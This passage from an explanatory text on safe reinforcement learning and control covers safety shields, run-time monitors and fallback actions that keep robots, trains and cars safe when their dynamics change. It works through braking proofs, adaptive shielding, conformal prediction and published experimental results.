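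Any such test depends on how closely what the monitor measures tracks what can hurt someone. The slip rate is a good stand-in for the danger of ice. But if the edge of the ledge starts to crumble, the robot may fall more often without slipping more often, and a monitor that counts slips will not raise an alarm.

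## Safety filters that re-estimate the dynamics

An alarm that stops a skill also ends the task. A shield leaves the skill running and changes only some of its actions. For example, a robot on an icy ledge might keep its stored walk but take shorter steps near the edge. The shield needs a model of the dynamics to predict which steps are unsafe. If that model describes a dry ledge, the shield will let the skill's dangerous steps through. This is why the diabetes shield adjusted its forecasts to each patient's recent readings.

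### Proofs about a fixed model

Some shields come with a mathematical proof of safety. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that must stop before a fixed point e on the track. In each control cycle of up to T seconds, the train either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. If its position is x and its speed is v, the shield lets it accelerate only when

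$$x+vT+\frac{AT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e$$

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers during one cycle of acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. Engineers can prove that a train under this rule never passes e, however many cycles it runs, using a formal logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The driver can be any program, including a learned policy.

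The proof is correct, but it applies to trains that brake at rate B. Suppose a train travels at 20 m/s, accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and brakes at 1 m/s², with one-second cycles. The rule lets it accelerate if at least 230.4 metres remain. Wet leaves then cut its braking to 0.8 m/s². If it accelerates with 231 metres left, it needs about 283 metres to stop and overshoots by about 52 metres.

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks for such a mismatch at run time. It derives a monitor from the verified model and compares each observed movement with those the model allows. If the train slows less than it should, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies, and a fallback such as emergency braking takes over. But a monitor can't detect weak brakes until the train uses them. In this example, the train first brakes with 211 metres left and needs 263 to stop,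 so the alarm, though correct, comes too late to prevent an overrun.

Nathan Fulton and Platzer extended this to learning agents in 2018. While observations fit the model, their agent explores only actions proved safe. When observations stop fitting, it may try other actions, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. In 2019 they gave an agent several candidate models. It discards any model that its observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. This protects the agent if one of the candidates is correct, so someone must have included a model that covers wet leaves in advance.

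### Bounds that tighten with data

Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with unknown numbers. In their second train example, the driver commands an acceleration u, and the train's actual acceleration is

$$a=\theta u+\varphi$$

where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield stores a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, written θ_low and φ_high, and assumes that full braking slows the train by at least θ_low·B − φ_high.

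Suppose the bounds start at 0.7 and 0.1, with B again 1 m/s². The guaranteed braking rate is 0.6 m/s², and the train needs 333 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The train then measures how it responds to commands. If a command of 0.5 produces an acceleration of 0.45 and a command of −0.5 produces −0.40, the difference suggests that θ is about 0.85. Each measurement is noisy, so the shield combines many before it moves a bound. Once the bounds reach 0.83 and 0.03, the guaranteed rate is 0.8 m/s² and the stopping distance is 250 metres. The train can now run faster near the end of the track without weakening the proof.

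Engineers write the update rules in a special language and prove that each one is sound, so a bound can be wrong only because of unlucky noise. They must also show that tightening the bounds never makes a state already proved safe unsafe.

The shield assumes that θ and φ are constant, which is a problem for a stored skill. It replaces a bound only with a tighter one. If leaves start to fall halfway through the journey, the true θ may drop below the bound learned on clean rails, but the shield will keep using it.

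In a further example, the slope of the track varies with position, and the engineer supplies a limit, k, on how much its effect can change per metre. The bound from a measurement therefore loosens as the train moves away from where it was taken. If the slope adds at most 0.05 m/s² at one point and k is 0.0002 m/s² per metre, the bound 200 metres later is 0.09 m/s². An engineer could probably treat worsening brakes the same way, by letting old bounds loosen over time. That requires a limit on how quickly braking can worsen, and there may be no such limit when the train reaches a patch of ice.

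### Adaptive Shielding, step by step

Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, use a learned model instead of an engineer's equations. They first train a few neural networks, called *basis functions*, on 1,000 recorded episodes in which gravity, mass, friction and other hidden parameters vary. The predicted next state is a weighted sum of the networks' outputs:

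$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The networks g stay fixed after training. During a task, the robot uses least squares to estimate the weights b from its recent transitions, choosing the weights that minimize the total squared prediction error. This is fast because it only requires inverting a k-by-k matrix.

An invented case with a single basis function shows the calculation. The function is the distance the robot intends to move. On a polished floor, the robot intended steps of 10, 10 and 8 cm and travelled 15.2, 14.7 and 12.1 cm. The least-squares weight is

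$$b=\frac{10\times15.2+10\times14.7+8\times12.1}{10^2+10^2+8^2}\approx1.50$$

so the robot should expect to travel one and a half times as far as it intends. It's now 18 cm from a drop and is considering three steps.

The shield subtracts an uncertainty margin from each predicted distance. If the robot's prediction error rarely exceeds Γ, the margin is 2Γ, because the robot's position and the hazard's position may both be wrong.

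| Intended step | Distance left after margin, old weight of 1 | Distance left after margin, new weight of 1.5 | Decision with the new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 cm | 3 cm | −3.5 cm | Block |
| 10 cm | 6 cm | 1 cm | Allow |
| 6 cm | 10 cm | 7 cm | Allow |

A shield with the old weight would have allowed all three steps, and the longest would have sent the robot over the edge.

The full method skips these calculations when the robot is far enough from every hazard. Otherwise it samples several actions from the policy, often ten, and picks at random from the highest-scoring ones that pass. If none passes, the robot takes the sampled action with the highest safety score. The shield can therefore choose only from actions the policy proposes, so if a stored skill proposes only long steps, the shield can't choose a short one.

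Kwon and colleagues also change the policy. It takes the weights b as an input and earns a bonus during training for avoiding actions with high long-term cost. The shield can wrap a policy that lacks both features, but the main results come from policies trained with both, not from old skills with a filter added afterwards.

### Results on unfamiliar robots

The tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Two robots, Point and Car, had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle while staying away from hazards or inside a boundary. Training scaled each hidden parameter by a random factor between 0.3 and 1.7. The test on unseen parameters used factors from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, except that damping in the circle task took only high values. Three of the four tasks also gained two hazards in this test. Each method had three trained policies,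 each tested for 100 episodes.

Kwon and colleagues plot the results of this test but don't give the numbers. In every task, combining the shield with the training bonus put the method near the corner of the plot with high reward and few violations. Using only one also worked well, but less consistently. Of the six comparison algorithms, CPO and Saute had few violations but earned little reward, and the other four gave uneven results. The comparison favoured those six in one respect, because they received the true hidden parameters while the new method had to infer them.

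For PPO-Lag, one of the base algorithms, the paper gives only the percentage of steps with a safety violation at the end of training, within the familiar range.

| Task | PPO-Lag | With training bonus | With bonus and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35% | 2.79% | 2.86% |
| Point, button | 2.94% | 2.44% | 2.87% |
| Point, push | 1.15% | 0.59% | 0.92% |
| Point, circle | 13.38% | 2.15% | 2.42% |
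| Car, goal | 3.36% | 3.60% | 3.79% |
| Car, button | 3.58% | 3.78% | 3.35% |
| Car, push | 1.14% | 0.99% | 1.12% |
| Car, circle | 2.57% | 1.74% | 1.01% |

The bonus cut the average from 3.9% to 2.3%, and adding a shield with ten sampled actions left it at 2.3%. With 5, 20 or 50 sampled actions, the average was between 2.1% and 2.6%. In familiar conditions, nearly all the benefit came from training the policy with the bonus. Judging by the plots, the shield may matter more under unfamiliar dynamics, but an engineer who only adds the shield to an old skill shouldn't expect the combined method's results.

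Kwon and colleagues found that sampling more actions did not consistently help, and they attribute this to prediction errors. When the predictions are poor, the best-scoring action may be one whose danger the model has underestimated.

The shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

### A guarantee about averages

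The accompanying theorem limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε̄ is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. The experiments set δ to 2%. If some action always passes, violations happen on at most 2% of steps. If none passes on a tenth of the steps, the limit rises to 11.8%. In five of the eight tasks in the table, the shielded policy's rate was above 2%, which the theorem permits because ε̄ can be greater than zero.

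A limit of 2% of steps is also weak when a single violation is a disaster. On the icy ledge, a 2% chance of a fall per step adds up to an 18.3% chance per crossing. To keep the risk of a crossing under 2%, δ would have to be about 0.2%. Ordinary conformal prediction would then need at least 495 recorded errors to set the margin, compared with 49 for a δ of 2%.

The theorem assumes that the margin is right with probability 1 − δ on every step. To maintain it, the shield uses *adaptive conformal prediction*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 for data whose distribution changes. In its basic form, the method replaces δ with a working value δ_t and updates it after each prediction:

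$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\eta\,(\delta-m_t)$$

Here m_t is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. A miss lowers δ_t, which widens the next margin, and a success narrows it slightly. Whatever the data, the share of misses over T steps differs from δ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\delta_1,1-\delta_1)+\eta}{\eta T}$$

With δ at 2% and η at 0.005, the bound guarantees a miss rate below about 2.2% after 100,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, the rate could still be as high as 22%, and after 100 steps the bound allows any rate.

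This guarantee limits the average error rate, but errors can still cluster just after a sudden change. A shield could be wrong on all of the first 20 steps on ice and right on the next 980, and its error rate would be exactly 2%. The update rule does react faster than its bound suggests. With the same settings and a starting δ_t of 2%, five misses in a row push δ_t below zero and make the margin infinite. No action passes an infinite margin, so the robot has to use its fallback, and by then it has already taken five badly predicted steps near the drop.

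The hidden parameters stay fixed within each episode, so the experiments don't test sudden changes. For the first 100 steps of an episode, which would be ten crossings of the ledge, the shield collects prediction errors and runs without a margin.

The least-squares estimate also lags if the floor changes during a task. Suppose a robot fits its weight to the last 100 equal steps, and the floor became slippery ten steps ago. The ninety earlier steps fit a weight of 1.0 and the last ten fit 1.5, so the estimate is 1.05. A shorter window would react sooner but give noisier estimates.

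Knowing the new dynamics may not be enough either. Kwon and colleagues gave six standard algorithms the true parameters and compared training in a fixed environment with training in one that changed every episode. For the Point robot, total cost rose from 18.0 in the fixed environment to 38.4 in the changing one.

### Restoring the old dynamics

A shield adapts to the new conditions, but an agent can sometimes cancel the change instead, making the skill's original assumptions true again. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, demonstrate this with the simulated HalfCheetah robot. They trained a policy, ran it unchanged for 200,000 steps, and then halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. The policy kept applying the same torques, and its running performance dropped sharply.

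In this remedy, the policy chooses joint angles, and a separate low-level controller works out the torques. After the robot is lubricated, the same angles still give a good gait, but different torques are needed to produce them. One part of each torque is proportional to the joint's speed, and the controller can adjust the gain on that part. If natural damping falls from 2 units to 1, the controller can supply the missing unit this way. It finds the right gain by comparing each movement with a simple model of how the joints behaved before the change.

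With this controller, the fixed policy ran well again. A low-level controller whose gains didn't adapt was only slightly better than the original policy, so the recovery came from adapting the gains, not just from commanding angles.

The researchers designed this controller for the change they would make. It could adjust only the gain that offsets damping, and it needed a very small step size to stay stable. They also modified the standard update rule to handle the robot's contact with the ground, so its theoretical guarantees no longer held. The experiment measured running performance, not safety.

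A controller can compensate only for changes that its motors can counteract. For example, it can add damping to a joint but can't add grip to an icy floor. It may also hide a worsening problem. If a joint slowly fails, the robot keeps moving normally until the controller reaches its limit, so a monitor that tracks only movement won't detect the failure before then. The monitor should therefore track the controller's gain as well.

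### Acting before the change

Both responses begin after the dynamics have changed, but an agent can prepare for changes that follow a pattern. In Tomashevskiy's study of forecasted constraints, one network uses the first moments of each drive to infer the *context*, a short list of numbers that summarizes features such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers. A second network forecasts the contexts of later drives, with a margin for error. A third predicts a pessimistic value for the gap to nearby vehicles, and a filter rejects manoeuvres that could close that gap.

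The tests removed parts of the system in a simulated motorway merge where the context changed between drives 30% of the time.

| Version | Collision rate | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 17.52% | 19.4 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 27.5 |
| Constraint adjusted to current context | 2.74% | 16.3 |
| Forecast added, without a calibrated margin | 2.03% | 15.8 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 13.8 |

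The fixed constraint kept the largest distance but had 32 times as many collisions as the full method. Keeping more distance evidently doesn't guarantee more safety when the gap a car needs depends on the traffic. Forecasting helped little without the calibrated margin, which may have helped mainly by making the filter more cautious. As printed in the paper, the filter checks the gap k steps ahead against the context forecast for k drives ahead, although the context doesn't change during a drive.

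A robot needs data on past changes to forecast new ones. It could learn that the ledge freezes on most January mornings, but it couldn't predict ice that forms because someone spilled water in July.

The limits on adjustment speed deal with a different shortage, the time an agent needs to learn new behaviour. Tomashevskiy forecasts how far the context will move over the next ten updates and divides this by the largest move, apart from outliers, from which the agent recovered quickly in training. If the ratio ρ is above 1, the method lowers the highest risk that an action may carry:

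$$\tau=\tau_0-\lambda\max(0,\rho-1)$$

If the normal limit τ₀ and λ are both 10%, and the forecast change is 1.5 times the largest the agent can handle, then ρ is 1.5 and the limit falls to 5%.

A stored skill that doesn't learn would have to keep the tighter limit until the old conditions returned. The ratio is also only as good as the learned measure of context. That measure may place two equally safe traffic patterns far apart, and it may barely distinguish a dry road from an icy one until the car brakes.

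### When stopping is safe

Each of these filters needs a fallback action for when nothing passes its check. Tomashevskiy's forecasting filter brakes and stays in lane. Adaptive Shielding takes the best of the sampled actions, even though all of them failed the check.

The train's brakes are a better fallback because the proof covers them. The rule lets the train accelerate only if it can still stop afterwards, so braking remains available in every later cycle. Adaptive Shielding usually looks only one or two steps ahead and relies on training to avoid longer-term danger, so a sliding robot may take a safe step that leaves it with no safe step to follow.

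A fallback is also a skill, and the change that triggers it may also stop it from working. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in about 29 metres if it can brake at 7 m/s². On ice, at 1 m/s², it needs 200 metres. A filter that starts to brake 50 metres from an obstacle can therefore handle almost any surprise except a loss of grip. Engineers should test a fallback under the worst conditions in which it might have to run, which are often worse than those in which the original skill runs.

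Whether it is safe to stop depends on what happens while the agent does nothing:

- A robot with both feet on a ledge can wait for hours. One that hops on a single leg falls if it stops in mid-stride.
- An insulin pump that stops protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but over several hours it harms one who makes no insulin.
- A program that pauses before deleting a file loses nothing. If it has deleted the old version and not yet uploaded the new one, it should finish the upload or restore the backup.

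A person can take over safely only with enough time and the right information. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in that time. The filter would have to hand over control at least that far before the danger, or keep the car safe by itself until the driver is ready. Software agents can usually wait longer, so asking a person is a better default for them. But asking Grigorev would have saved his course platform only if the request had included the fact that the list of systems had changed. A request for approval should include which precondition failed and what the action will now affect.

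### Filters have preconditions too

Every filter that protects a skill from changed dynamics also makes assumptions about those dynamics. The adaptive train shield assumes a linear relationship between commands and acceleration. Adaptive Shielding assumes that some mixture of its basis functions resembles the new conditions. That assumption probably holds when friction falls between two familiar values, but it fails when a button that used to save a draft now publishes it, because no mixture of the old responses includes publishing. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when people trust the guarantee outside its assumptions or when the training data cover extreme dynamics poorly.

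An engineer could add a monitor that checks the filter, for instance by raising an alarm when the filter's prediction errors grow. The monitor would then need a threshold, data from normal conditions and a fallback, each with its own assumptions. Every further layer would add assumptions too, but layers can still reduce the risk if each relies on weaker assumptions than the one it protects. The ledge walk requires the chance of a fall to stay below 0.00202 per step. A good filter might require only that the floor's slipperiness stays within a broad range and changes slowly. A rope between the robot and the rock depends on its anchor rather than the floor, and an engineer can test the anchor with a heavy weight before the robot sets out.
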